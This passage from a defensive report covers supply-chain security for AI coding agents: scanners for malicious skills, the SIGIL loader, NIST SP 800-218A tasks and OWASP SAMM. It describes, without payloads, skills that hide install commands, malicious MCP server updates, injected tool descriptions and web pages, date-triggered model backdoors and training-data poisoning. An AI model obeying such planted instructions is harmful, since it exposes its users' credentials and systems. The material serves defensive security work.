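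Locate-and-Judge missed 22 confirmed malicious skills that the larger model caught when it read them in full. Thirteen of these hid an installation command in a single encoded line, and attacks through installation instructions are the most common kind on ClawHub. Etteib and colleagues suggest a second, full reading to catch these cases. The scanner flagged none of the 2,512 skills it examined on skills.sh, but this doesn't show that the registry was safe, because a copied skill would have passed any scan made before the attackers changed it.

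### Checking a skill each time it loads

Even a perfect scanner can check only the version it receives. Shen and colleagues designed a system, SIGIL, to ensure that an agent loads exactly the version that reviewers approved.

A developer submits a skill with a list of the tools and data it needs. At least five auditors examine it, using whatever methods they choose, and vote on whether it is safe. Votes from auditors with better records count more. If the skill passes, SIGIL stores its contents or hash in a registry where nobody can alter a record unnoticed. Each time an agent requests the skill, a separate program called the loader checks it against that record and refuses it if anything has changed. The loader also checks the skill's permissions. When an agent uses several skills together, the user must approve any permission that only one of them has.

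Shen and colleagues tested the loader with 250 altered copies of 50 clean skills. The loader rejected all of them, as one would expect from a hash check. When the researchers submitted the altered copies for review as new versions, the reviewers' tools rejected 95.1%. The remaining copies, about 12, would have been approved, and the loader would then have accepted them as genuine.

Loading a skill took between 52 and 158 milliseconds on average, depending on where the registry stored its records. Users would hardly notice this delay next to a language model's response time. Reviewing a skill takes more resources, with the most expensive method using about 419,000 tokens per skill. That is 2.8% of the monthly allowance that the researchers assumed for a $20 subscription, or about 56 cents, but several auditors have to review each skill, and every update needs another review.

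Shen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the review by combining six automated methods with equal votes. On 779 malicious and 300 benign skills, the combination missed 1.5% of the malicious ones, compared with 5.7% for the best single method, and rejected 4.5% of the benign ones. They acknowledge that these results could be better than those on an independent sample, because scanner results had helped to select and label the skills. They also did not test the full system of human auditors with different reputations.

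The 4.5% false positive rate would be a serious problem on a large registry. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% are malicious, the rate Liu and colleagues found. The review would catch about 158 of the 160 malicious skills, but it would also reject about 4,500 harmless ones. About one rejected skill in 30 would be malicious. Skill authors would need a way to appeal, and each appeal would take someone's time.

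SIGIL also relies on honest auditors holding more than half of the voting influence. To encourage honesty, it requires auditors to put down a deposit, and they lose part of it when they vote against the majority. The penalty makes bribery less attractive, but it could also discourage an honest auditor who notices something that everyone else has missed. If later evidence proves that auditor right, SIGIL pays a reward, but Shen and colleagues concede that it may not cover the original loss.

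The check works only if agents cannot load skills any other way. An agent with a web browser or a terminal could read instructions from a website without using the loader. AIR's skill would also have passed the hash check, because its own files never changed. SIGIL's list of permissions could have prevented that attack by denying the skill network access, but many useful skills need network access.

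## NIST SP 800-218A: secure development practices for AI models

A company that runs an agent has to check models, packages, MCP servers and skills, and somebody has to be responsible for each check. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), published as SP 800-218, sets out such responsibilities for all kinds of software. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024), published in July 2024 as SP 800-218A, adapts the framework to AI. NIST calls the document a profile, meaning a version of the SSDF for a particular use. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model whose abilities could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

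### The SSDF's four groups

According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, the practices fall into four groups:

- Prepare the Organization (PO) is about having the right people, processes and tools in place. Here the company with the coding assistant might decide who may approve a new MCP server.
- Protect the Software (PS) is about preventing tampering and unauthorised access. It includes signing releases and recording where their components came from.
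- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) is about releasing software with few vulnerabilities, which includes checking the parts that other people made.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) is about finding the flaws that remain after release, fixing them and preventing similar ones.

Each group contains numbered practices, and each practice contains tasks. PW.4, for example, is the practice of reusing well-secured software, and PW.4.4 is the task of checking that third-party components meet the organisation's requirements.

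NIST describes the result of each task and leaves the method to the organisation, so the framework can suit both a bank and a two-person start-up. But two companies can both claim to follow PW.4.4 with very different checks. One might verify the developer's signature on every model, while the other might compare each download with a hash printed on the same web page. An attacker who controlled that page could replace both the model and the hash.

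### What the profile adds

Booth and colleagues kept the 42 tasks of SSDF version 1.1, with some rewording, and added six. One new task is to monitor development environments for suspicious behaviour. Two protect data and model weights, and three cover checking training data.

SP 800-218A gives each of its 48 tasks a priority. A High task is critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. A Medium task directly supports that security, and a Low task is useful but generally no more important than most others. Of the 48 tasks, 21 are rated High, 22 Medium and 5 Low, so the ratings are little help to a small company deciding where to start.

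Most tasks have extra items about AI, each marked R, C or N. A recommendation (R) is something the organisation should do, a consideration (C) is something it should think about doing, and a note (N) gives further information. PW.4.4.R2, for instance, is the second recommendation under PW.4.4.

SP 800-218A adds no items to ten of the SSDF's tasks. One is PO.5.2, a medium-priority task about securing developers' computers. The Shai-Hulud worms stole credentials from such computers, and coding agents often run on them. For this task, a company has only the SSDF's general advice, such as giving each user and program no more access than it needs.

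The profile is for three kinds of organisation. AI model producers develop their own models, AI system producers build software around a model, and AI system acquirers obtain a product or service that uses AI. The company with the coding assistant is a system producer because it built the assistant around someone else's model. It would be an acquirer if it had bought a finished assistant. If it trained its own adapter, it would also take on some of a model producer's tasks, since the profile covers fine-tuning.

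These organisations can agree on how to divide the work, specifying who is responsible for each task and how each party will show that it has done its part. For example, a model developer could promise to sign every release, and the company could promise to check the signatures. This works with a supplier that signs contracts, such as the vendor of the issue tracker. The volunteer who maintains the local MCP server and the people who wrote the three skills have no such agreement with the company, so the company has to do their share of the checking itself or choose other components.

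### Tasks for suppliers, data and weights

Twelve of the tasks bear most directly on the supply chain.

| Task | Priority | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| PO.1.3 | Medium | Give commercial suppliers its security requirements, including those for AI model development |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protect training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment data from unauthorised access and changes |
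| PS.1.3 | High | Protect model weights and configuration settings in the same way |
| PS.2.1 | Medium | Provide hashes or signatures so that acquirers can check a release |
| PS.3.2 | Medium | Keep and share provenance data for every component of a release |
| PW.3.1 | High | Look for signs of poisoning and tampering in data before training on it |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Record where the data came from and which data has no known origin |
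| PW.3.3 | Medium | Include adversarial samples in the training and testing data |
| PW.4.4 | High | Verify, scan and test acquired models and other components |
| PW.6.1 | Low | Use build tools with security features, and consider a safe format for saving models |
| RV.1.1 | High | Gather reports of vulnerabilities, and monitor the model's inputs and outputs |
| RV.2.2 | High | Plan how to respond to vulnerabilities, including when to stop using a model or roll it back |

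PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 are mainly for the model's producer. To protect the weights, Booth and colleagues recommend storing them apart from the training data, restricting access to them and monitoring them for changes. Their stronger measures include having several people approve a change and keeping the weights on computers with no network connection. Someone who downloads a model can't see whether its producer did any of this, but the company can apply PS.1.3 to its own saved copy. The coding assistant edits files and runs commands, so it should use an account that can read the weights but not overwrite them. Otherwise, a malicious skill could direct the assistant to replace its own model.

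Providing signatures (PS.2.1) is a Medium-priority task, while checking them falls under PW.4.4, which is High priority. A producer that deals with its High-priority tasks first might never provide signatures, leaving its customers with nothing reliable to check. A company can make signatures a condition of purchase under PO.1.3, but that task covers only commercial components.

Under PS.3.2, provenance records should cover a model's derivatives as well as the libraries and pipelines used to build it. Derivatives would include the company's adapter and the compressed copies of models that people run on laptops. PS.3.2 lists disclosing where the training data came from only as a consideration.

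An SBOM is one way to share these records. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) reports that its minimum contents have become stricter. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now expects an SBOM to list every component, including dependencies of dependencies, and to give a hash for each. The SBOM's author also has to distinguish missing information from withheld information. An SBOM for the coding assistant could therefore list the remote MCP server and state that its hash is unknown. The new minimum applies to AI systems but has no fields designed for them. CISA and its G7 partners published separate recommendations for AI in May 2026.

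Two High-priority tasks in the first group are more useful against hijacked builds than better provenance records. The TanStack malware carried an accurate provenance record, so better records would not have stopped the attack. Under PO.5.1, an organisation separates its development environments and gives each part of a pipeline only the access it needs. Neither LiteLLM nor TanStack had fully separated its release process from less trusted steps. Under PO.3.2, an organisation keeps its development tools secure. The SSDF's examples include regularly verifying each tool's integrity and provenance, which LiteLLM could have done for its unpinned vulnerability scanner.

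The PW.3 tasks deal with poisoned training data. For PW.3.1, Booth and colleagues suggest methods such as filtering and anomaly detection. Souly and colleagues found in their experiments that 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt a model but 100 were not, so a filter would not have needed to find all 250. But an attacker could respond by publishing more.

SP 800-218A notes in PW.3.2 that the origin of data is not always known. A producer can record the address of a web page and the date of the download, but often not who wrote the page. This provenance record is still useful after an attack, because the producer can use it to find and remove everything that came from the same site.

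The adversarial samples in PW.3.3 are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Training on them may help a model resist prompt injection, but the *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that it is a poor way to remove backdoors. Only someone who trains a model can carry out the PW.3 tasks, so a company that downloads finished weights can at most ask for the records.

### Scanning and safe file formats

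PW.4.4 is probably the most important task for a company that builds an agent from other people's parts. Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the integrity, provenance and security of acquired AI components before using them. The components they list include datasets, configuration parameters and adaptation layers, a term that would cover the company's adapter. They also recommend scanning and thoroughly testing these components for vulnerabilities and malicious content.

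Verifying provenance would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, because the repository did not belong to OpenAI. It would have exposed a model uploaded under a reused account name only if the company required the original developer's signature, because the author and title would have matched the original's.

The advice on scanning is harder to follow. PW.7.2, another High task, includes a recommendation to scan all models for backdoors, but no existing method can reliably find them. A company could do everything in PW.4.4 and PW.7.2 and still load a backdoored model. Booth and colleagues accept that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, and advise organisations to document whatever their secure development practices don't cover. For the adapter, the company would record that the file passed a malware scan but that nobody has ruled out hidden behaviour.

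The profile gives much lower priority to choosing a file format that cannot run code, which appears as a consideration under PW.6.1, a Low-priority task about build tools. For pickle files, this ordering seems wrong, because using safetensors instead gives better protection than a clean scan. When a developer offers a model in both formats, choosing safetensors takes almost no extra effort.

The rating applies to the whole of PW.6.1, most of which concerns compilers and similar tools. Booth and colleagues expect organisations to set their own priorities, so a company can treat safe formats as essential and require them from its commercial suppliers. But a company that completed every High task and no others could still be loading pickle files that had passed a scan.

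### Stopping or rolling back a model

RV.1.1 and RV.2.2 apply when a check misses a problem. Under RV.1.1, an organisation logs and analyses the model's inputs and outputs and follows databases of vulnerabilities and incidents. The databases should include reports about the software libraries used to build models, so the task covers more than the weights.

Under RV.2.2, a company decides in advance when it would stop using a model and when it would return to an earlier version. Booth and colleagues also suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue the work by other means, which is useful preparation for a company that depends on an agent. If the coding assistant's adapter began to leak credentials, the developers would need to know whether they could work without the assistant that same day.

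Rolling back works only if the company has kept an earlier version, which is covered by PS.3.1, a Low-priority task about archiving releases. If the company skipped that task, the old version might no longer be in the registry. Even an archived version might not be safe. If a backdoor activates on a set date, like the one in *SilentCall*, a company could store several backdoored versions before it notices anything. It would then need a model from a different source and would have to replace any credentials the agent had already exposed.

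### Tools and skills

The profile covers the development of AI models and their integration into other software, but not the deployment or operation of AI systems. It came out four months before Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, so Booth and colleagues could not have had MCP servers in mind. NIST addresses the operation of agents separately, in sets of security controls that it calls overlays.

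Some tasks cross this boundary. Logging a model's inputs and outputs and stopping its use are both partly operational. PW.5.1, a high-priority task, includes advice to validate prompts and other inputs and to sanitise or drop any that cause problems. A system producer could apply this to web pages and tool results. However, David C's comparison with SQL injection suggests that there may be no way to remove every malicious instruction from text that a model has to read.

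The best argument for applying the profile to tools and skills is that PW.4.4 covers commercial, open-source and "all other third-party software components" throughout their life cycles. The profile works better for some of these components than for others.

A local MCP server and its dependencies are software components in the ordinary sense. On a strict reading, a company that used postmark-mcp would have had to check version 1.0.16 as well as the version it first installed. But the two AI recommendations under PW.4.4 refer to checks before use, and neither ties approval to an exact version. A company could have read them as requiring a single review, approved version 1.0.15 and let its installer fetch 1.0.16. The SSDF's example of checking regularly for publicly known vulnerabilities would not have helped during the eight days before Koi published its findings.

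Skills are harder to classify under the profile, because the dangerous part is often plain text. A bundled script is clearly software, but the instructions could count as an acquired AI component, since they direct the model much as a system prompt does. They could also fall under PW.7, whose definition of human-readable code includes any form of code that the organisation considers human-readable. A company could treat skill instructions and tool descriptions as human-readable code and review them as carefully as source code. That would be a sensible policy, but nothing in the profile requires it.

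With a remote MCP server, the company has no code to scan. It can agree with the vendor on who does which task and test how the server behaves, but it has to rely on the vendor's assurances for the rest. PW.4.4 helps even less with the web page in AIR's demonstration, because the agent fetched the page at runtime and no one had acquired it as a component. The same is true of the library that the travel agent installs because a blog post suggested it.

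Coding agents are a partial exception to the limit on scope. A coding assistant is one of the company's development tools, and the laptop it runs on is part of a development environment. The company should therefore secure the assistant under PO.3.2 and monitor its behaviour under PO.5.3, both High-priority tasks. If the assistant adds a package to the company's product, the package becomes a third-party component of software under development, and PW.4.4 applies no matter who chose it. Booth and colleagues also treat code written by people and by AI alike, because they assume that someone will evaluate all of it before use. These tasks are much less useful for an agent that handles contracts or customer email, because it has no part in software development.

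Booth and colleagues describe the profile as a starting point, not a checklist, and expect organisations to adapt or omit items to suit their own risks. Faulting the profile for leaving out a particular tool is therefore a little unfair. But this flexibility makes a supplier's claim to follow SP 800-218A hard to interpret, because the supplier may have left out tasks that matter to its customer. A buyer would learn more by asking which tasks the supplier carried out and what evidence it kept.

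The profile also has no implementation examples, although NIST was considering adding some. PW.4.4.R2 recommends testing an acquired model but doesn't specify how long to test it, which tools to use or what result would be good enough. Readers have to combine the profile with the SSDF's own examples, which are mostly about ordinary software. Some of these transfer well, such as keeping a repository of approved open-source components, from which a company could let its agents install packages.

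### The draft of version 1.2

NIST wrote the profile to carry out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That month, NIST (2025) still described the profile on its website as supporting the order. The current page no longer mentions the order, but NIST continues to list the profile as a final publication. The revocation changed little for private companies, because they could always choose whether to use the profile. The profile still refers readers to the revoked order for the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

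A later order, from June 2025, directed NIST to update the SSDF itself. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), published as a draft in December 2025, adds two practices.

PO.6 covers continuous improvement. For example, after an incident, an organisation might add tools to scan what its suppliers deliver. A company that had read about the ClawHavoc skills could cite PO.6 to justify scanning the text of skills as well as their code.

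PS.4 deals with updates and is more relevant to agents. Producers should test each release, deliver it in stages, let customers return to an earlier version and keep the update system reliable. Preferably, customers should also control which updates they receive. If the issue tracker's vendor offered that control for its remote MCP server, the company could stay on a version it had already tested.

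PS.4 is mainly meant to stop a faulty update from disrupting customers, but some of its measures would also limit the harm from a malicious one. If a producer releases an update to a few customers first and waits for their reports, a tampered update will reach fewer people before someone notices. This assumes that the attacker has to use the producer's normal release process. The people who compromised LiteLLM bypassed it by uploading their versions directly to PyPI. The publisher of postmark-mcp was itself the source of the harm, so it had no reason to offer its users more control.

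The draft also adds an example under PW.4.4 of regularly reviewing third-party libraries for changes of ownership. Such a review could help with accounts and domains that pass to strangers, if the company extends it to models and servers. It would not have helped with postmark-mcp, which had the same owner throughout. Like all the SSDF's examples, it is optional.

Booth and colleagues did not move the profile's AI tasks into the draft, so version 1.2 would not replace SP 800-218A. In the profile, PW.3.1 is the task of checking training data for poisoning, but in the SSDF it is an old number for a task about suppliers that is now PO.1.3. To avoid confusion, a contract that refers to PW.3.1 should also name the document.

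NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026. At the end of May, its project page still listed version 1.1, from February 2022, as final. A contract that refers to the SSDF should specify the version, or a supplier could reasonably argue that it never agreed to PS.4.

### Supplier attestation in the United States

For a time, the US government used the SSDF to set conditions for its suppliers. A September 2022 policy required federal agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. The White House approved a standard form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Producers filled in the form based on their own assessment of their work.

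The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". OMB also argued that the old policy neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

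Agencies can still use the form and can decide whether to request SBOMs. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expects the change to create more uncertainty for government contractors, since each agency may now ask for something different.

In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner disputes that the form was a great burden. He directs SAFECode, an industry group that publishes advice on secure development, and thinks almost any organisation with a mature security programme would meet the SSDF's requirements anyway. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of the SSDF's practices. If Lipner is right, companies that were already careful had to do little more to comply, so the form's value would have depended on whether it made less careful companies improve. Neither he nor OMB offers evidence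 on that.

The form would have done little for an agent's supply chain in any case. The White House approved it four months before NIST published SP 800-218A, so it did not draw on the finished profile's tasks for data and weights. It was also designed for producers that supply the government, so the volunteers and strangers who publish free skills and MCP servers had no reason to sign it.

Companies and agencies can still use the SSDF to question their suppliers. In July 2026, SAFECode and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security standards, released a new version of an SSDF-based guide to assessing software security (CIS and SAFECode, 2026). The guide links the practices to evidence that a producer can show a customer or assessor, which is more informative than a signed promise.

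CISA has given federal agencies advice on software that comes without a contract. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), agencies should assess open-source software before they adopt it, keep an inventory of its components, regularly check that each project remains trustworthy, and replace projects that no longer receive support. An agency that followed this advice would stop using the archived MCP servers that Glow Labs found coding agents installing, as long as the servers appeared in its inventory. If an agent had installed one without reporting it, the agency would first have to discover it.

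## OWASP SAMM: measuring a secure development programme

The SSDF lists results that an organisation should achieve, but has no scale for how consistently it achieves them. The company with the coding assistant could truthfully say that it checks third-party components even if it checked every package in the product it sells but nothing that its developers' agents install. OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) provides a way to measure this consistency. A company answers 90 questions about its own work and gets a score from 0 to 3.

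### Functions, practices, streams and levels

OWASP's *The Model* credits Pravir Chandra with the original version of SAMM, from 2009. Version 2 divides software security into the business functions of Governance, Design, Implementation, Verification and Operations. Each function has three security practices, and each practice has two streams. For example, OWASP's *Secure Build* describes a practice within Implementation that has one stream on the build process and another on software dependencies. Each stream has one activity at each of three maturity levels, and the activities usually become harder and more formal at higher levels. The model has 90 activities in total, with a question for each.

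Most questions have four possible answers: no, yes for some applications, yes for at least half, and yes for most or all. Each question has quality criteria for judging whether a yes is justified. OWASP doesn't expect organisations to reach the top level in every practice, and each organisation sets its own targets for each one.

SAMM is useful for more than measurement because its activities are more specific than the SSDF's tasks. For example, the SSDF's task PW.4.4 doesn't specify how to check third-party components, whereas SAMM's most advanced dependency activity includes making a build fail if it contains an unapproved component. A company could use the SSDF to agree with its suppliers on who does what, and SAMM to track its own progress.

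Four parts of SAMM bear directly on suppliers. None of them mentions language models, MCP servers or skills, so applying them to the coding assistant, as this section does below, is an interpretation and not OWASP's advice. The company should list every agent as an application before it answers the assessment questions. If it lists only the products it sells, the assistant won't affect its score.

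### Software Dependencies

At level 1 of this stream, a company keeps a bill of materials for each application. For every dependency, OWASP recommends recording its version, licence and source, where the application uses it, and whether anyone still maintains it. The company should be able to quickly identify which applications a newly published vulnerability affects. It should also have analysed its dependencies and dealt with the findings at least once in the last three months.

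At level 2 the company approves dependencies against set criteria and keeps them in a central repository from which it can build all its software. It regularly checks that each one is still supported, has no serious known flaws and is used for a good reason. At level 3 the approved list specifies exact versions, and a build fails if it contains anything else. The company also tests its dependencies, and their own dependencies, much as it tests its own code, and looks for backdoors.

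For the coding assistant, the three levels could mean the following.

| Level | Model and adapter | MCP server | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the source and hash of both files | Record the package and version, or the address of a remote server | Record the author, the registry and a hash of the whole folder |
| 2 | Keep approved copies, in safetensors where possible | Install local servers only from the company's own repository | Install only copies that somebody has read in full |
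| 3 | Refuse to load weights whose hash is not on the list | Refuse to start an unlisted version, and compare a remote server's tool list with the approved one | Refuse to load a folder that has changed |

The level 1 records are mainly useful after an attack. When Zenity exposed the copied skills on skills.sh, a company with such records could have found the affected laptops within minutes. A quarterly analysis would not have helped against the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI quarantined in under three hours. OWASP's criterion for finding affected applications refers only to CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. Malicious skills and backdoored models may never receive a CVE, so companies should also be able to search their records by author and file hash.

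Level 3 addresses the weakness exploited in the postmark-mcp attack. Unlike PW.4.4, SAMM's approved list covers exact versions, so version 1.0.16 would have needed its own approval. However, the check OWASP describes runs during the build, and agents load many components later, including MCP servers set to fetch their latest version. The company would have to run the same check on the laptop whenever the assistant starts a server or loads a skill.

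The advice to test dependencies the same way as the company's own code also works better for some dependencies than others. OWASP recommends static analysis, which examines code without running it. This suits a local MCP server, but it can't detect a backdoor in model weights or determine whether a paragraph in a skill is an attack.

### Supplier Security

This stream belongs to the Security Requirements practice and covers the suppliers themselves. At level 1, OWASP recommends assessing each supplier with a checklist or interviews, preferably with people in several roles. At level 2, the company signs agreements that specify each side's responsibilities, such as a penetration test before every major release or a deadline for fixing flaws. At level 3, it works closely with suppliers, using similar development processes and tools. If a supplier cannot meet the requirements, the company adds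 compensating controls, which are extra checks of its own.

The vendor of the issue tracker fits this description well. The company could ask it for notice before the tool descriptions on the remote server change, and for a prompt warning after any break-in. The company probably has no such agreement with the developer of the open-weight model, but it could answer part of a questionnaire from published documents, including whether the developer signs its releases. The volunteer behind the local MCP server and the people who wrote the three skills have no obligations to the company. For these components, the useful part of the stream is the advice on compensating controls. The company could, for example, run the server in isolation or rewrite a skill in-house.

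Even a simple supplier check might have protected users of postmark-mcp if they had asked Postmark, which would have told them that it had not published the package. But a questionnaire to the independent developer, whose public record looked normal, might have produced reassuring answers.

OWASP's *SAMM Scoring* describes this stream as covering supply chain risks in outsourced development and suggests a low or even zero target for organisations that don't outsource. The company with the coding assistant hires no outside programmers, so it could reasonably follow that advice while relying on strangers for most of its agent. Anyone who uses SAMM for agents should define a supplier as whoever can change a part of the agent, with or without a contract.

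### Threat Assessment

The Threat Assessment practice helps a company decide where to start, since it can't examine every part equally closely. In the first stream, the company ranks its applications by risk. At level 1, OWASP suggests five to ten questions, such as whether the application handles financial data or is accessible from the internet, and a simple rating of high, medium or low. At level 2, the company uses a more detailed, quantified method and keeps the results in a central inventory. At level 3, it reviews the results regularly and whenever circumstances change.

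The coding assistant could get a fairly low risk rating from the level 1 questions because it is an internal tool that handles no payments. The company should add questions about whether the agent runs commands, which credentials it holds and whether it reads text from strangers. The level 2 method is a better fit because it includes the effect of one application on others. An assistant that can edit the code of every product should have a risk rating at least as high as that of the most sensitive product.

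The second stream is threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone could attack a system and what to do about it. OWASP recommends starting with the high-risk applications, using a whiteboard and a simple checklist such as STRIDE, whose initials stand for six kinds of threat, including tampering and information disclosure. Level 2 adds a standard method, training and defined events that trigger an update. By level 3, the company reuses what it has learned, automates part of the work and reviews its threat models regularly, for example once a year.

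To save time, OWASP suggests at level 1 that a team adding a function to an existing application look only at the new function. This is risky for agents. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the messages leaked from a server that nobody had changed. Before connecting another MCP server, the company should therefore consider what that server's tool descriptions could make the agent do with the tools it already has.

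The team should also update its threat model when the assistant's underlying model changes. Kan and colleagues found that the same malicious tool description could succeed every time with one model and never with another. For a new skill, the team could examine what the instructions would do with the assistant's full permissions, since the skill's task may need very few of them. A yearly review would be too infrequent to be the only safeguard, because a remote server's tools can change between sessions.

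### Patching and Updating

OWASP's *Environment Management* describes a practice with two streams, one of which is patching applications already in use. At level 1, a company keeps an up-to-date list of components, watches public sources for vulnerabilities and installs fixes as best it can. At level 2, it patches on a regular schedule and has rules for which fixes come first. If a critical flaw has no fix yet, it can add other protections or disable the affected feature. At level 3, it tracks the state of updates across all its applications and treats a missed update as a security defect.

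Local MCP servers fit this process best. A company at level 1 should have noticed the flaw in MCP Inspector and updated to version 0.14.1. The level 2 option of disabling a feature suits the archived MCP servers that Glow Labs found, because nobody plans to fix them. With a remote server, the vendor decides when to install a fix, and the company can only ask about the fix or disconnect.

Model weights don't get small fixes the way software does. A developer usually releases a new version of the whole model, which may behave differently in ways unrelated to the flaw, so the company has to test the new version before switching. The company also has to reread a corrected skill, because the update that fixes a mistake could add a harmful instruction.

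The level 3 rule needs an exception for malicious updates. On 24 March 2026, a company that had missed the latest LiteLLM release was safer than one that had installed it. A three-day waiting period would put a company behind on almost every package, and a dashboard that counted each delay as a defect would pressure staff to shorten the wait. The company could start counting delays only after the waiting period, except for fixes to known flaws.

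It should also use the level 2 prioritization rules before creating a defect for every outdated component, because few of the vulnerable dependencies that Li and colleagues found in skills were useful to an attacker.

### How the score can hide a gap

SAMM scores each answer 0 for no, 0.25 for some applications, 0.5 for at least half and 1 for most or all. The three answer scores in a stream add up to a stream score between 0 and 3. The practice score is the average of its two streams, the function score is the average of its practices, and the overall score is the average of the five functions.

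Suppose the company has an excellent build process and answers "most or all" to all three questions about it, but does nothing about dependencies. In Secure Build, the build process stream scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the dependencies stream scores 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the practice score is (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5 out of 3. Another company that did a moderate amount in both streams could have the same score, although an attacker could exploit the first company's unmanaged dependencies.

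The gap is even harder to see in the overall score. Suppose a company scored 0 in Software Dependencies, Supplier Security, and Patching and Updating, and 3 in every other stream. Three of its 15 practices would score 1.5. Each is in a different function, so three functions would score 2.5 and the other two 3. The company would score 2.7 out of 3 overall despite doing almost nothing to manage its supply chain.

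The score for a single stream can also hide a gap, because covering most applications earns as many points as covering all of them. A company with bills of materials for nine of its ten applications gets the full mark at level 1 of Software Dependencies, even if the application without one is the agent.

Organisations sometimes chase high scores instead of reducing their risks, so OWASP proposes two other measures in *SAMM Scoring*. Percent to target adds up how far each activity falls short of its target, divides the total by the sum of the targets and subtracts the result from 1. Progress to date is the share of the gap between the first score and the target score that the organisation has closed. OWASP illustrates both with a team that builds web applications.

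| Secure Build activity | First score | Target | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the build process | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Automate the build process | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Enforce security checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Know the dependencies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Manage dependency risk | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Block builds with vulnerable dependencies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice score | 0.625 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

The team starts 2.25 points short of its 3.5-point target, or 36% of the way there. After three months it is 1 point short, or 71% of the way. Progress to date is (1.25 − 0.625) / (1.75 − 0.625), or about 56%. But all the improvement came from the build process, and the team still has no formal process for dependency risk. Such a gap is even harder to see when an activity's target is zero, because the activity can then never fall short. These measures discourage unnecessary work, but a company still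 needs to look at the supplier streams separately.

### How reliable a score is

SAMM scores also depend on who answers the questions. OWASP's *SAMM Assessment Guide* describes self-assessment as quicker and cheaper, but assessment by an independent expert as more accurate. It warns that teams may interpret the 90 questions differently or find them overwhelming. For interviews, it recommends three to five sessions of one and a half to two hours each.

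The guide advises interviewers to ask what has happened instead of what should happen, and to request evidence early. An assessor would learn more by asking a developer which MCP servers ran on their laptop yesterday, and then looking at the configuration, than by reading a policy that forbids unapproved servers. OWASP's *Step 2* recommends a full evidence-based assessment only for organisations that need to be certain of their scores. A company that has never listed its agents' parts should probably check this area more thoroughly than the rest.

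A well-supported score still may not predict fewer incidents. *The Model* calls SAMM effective but gives no incident data, and neither the assessment guide nor *SAMM Scoring* cites a comparison between scores and breaches. OWASP's *From Maturity to Mastery* (2026), a set of talk slides, lists negotiating cheaper cyber insurance among the uses of SAMM. An insurer that offered a discount would presumably believe that a good score means less risk, but the discount alone wouldn't show that this is true.

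It would be difficult to collect good evidence on whether SAMM scores predict breaches. A mature company may look worse than a careless one because it discovers and reports attacks that the careless one never notices. Large companies may have both higher scores and more attackers. A useful study would compare similar companies, score them before any incident, and look at the supplier streams separately from the overall score. Without such evidence, a buyer should treat a supplier's score as a description of its security practices, not as an estimate of the chance of a breach.

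### The SAMM team's view of AI

The SAMM team set out its position on AI in OWASP's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (January 2026), a post based on a podcast with three team members. SAMM does not explicitly mention AI, but the team thinks it applies because AI systems also need practices such as threat modelling, testing and incident response. The team thinks SAMM's policy and compliance practices technically cover data poisoning, but only at a high level. It recommends using SAMM as a starting point and more specialised frameworks for detailed controls.

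That assessment of how SAMM applies to the coding assistant is fair. The approved list in Software Dependencies transfers well to MCP servers and skills, but only after the company has decided what to hash and where to enforce the list. The post is less helpful on the supply chain itself, because it covers training data, bias and prompt injection but not the tools and skills that agents get from outside.

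The team also warns of "maturity inflation". When developers use AI to produce code much faster, an earlier SAMM score may no longer describe the company's software. Suppose a company had bills of materials for 16 of its 20 applications and scored 1 on that question. If its developers then used agents to build another 180 small applications without recording their dependencies, only 8% of its applications would have bills of materials. The correct score would fall to 0.25, but the company would not know until it repeated the assessment.

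Agents can make dependency records out of date in the same way. Bloom Security estimates two to three direct installations a day on a developer's machine, which would add about 180 to 270 packages between quarterly reviews. Recording each installation automatically would be more useful than sending out a questionnaire more often.

The team plans to revise SAMM's wording to suit generative AI, add guidance on risks such as prompt injection, and link to OWASP's specialised AI projects. The AI tag page on OWASP's SAMM site lists only the January post. The June slides from Vienna describe the first dependency activity in the same words as before.

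### OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment

OWASP has a separate maturity model for AI, the AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), which came out on 11 August 2025, according to the security company Adversa AI. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* describes it as an adaptation of SAMM. Five of its eight domains have the same names as SAMM's functions, and the other three are Responsible AI, Data Management and Privacy. AIMA also keeps SAMM's three maturity levels and the choice between a quick questionnaire and a detailed assessment with evidence.

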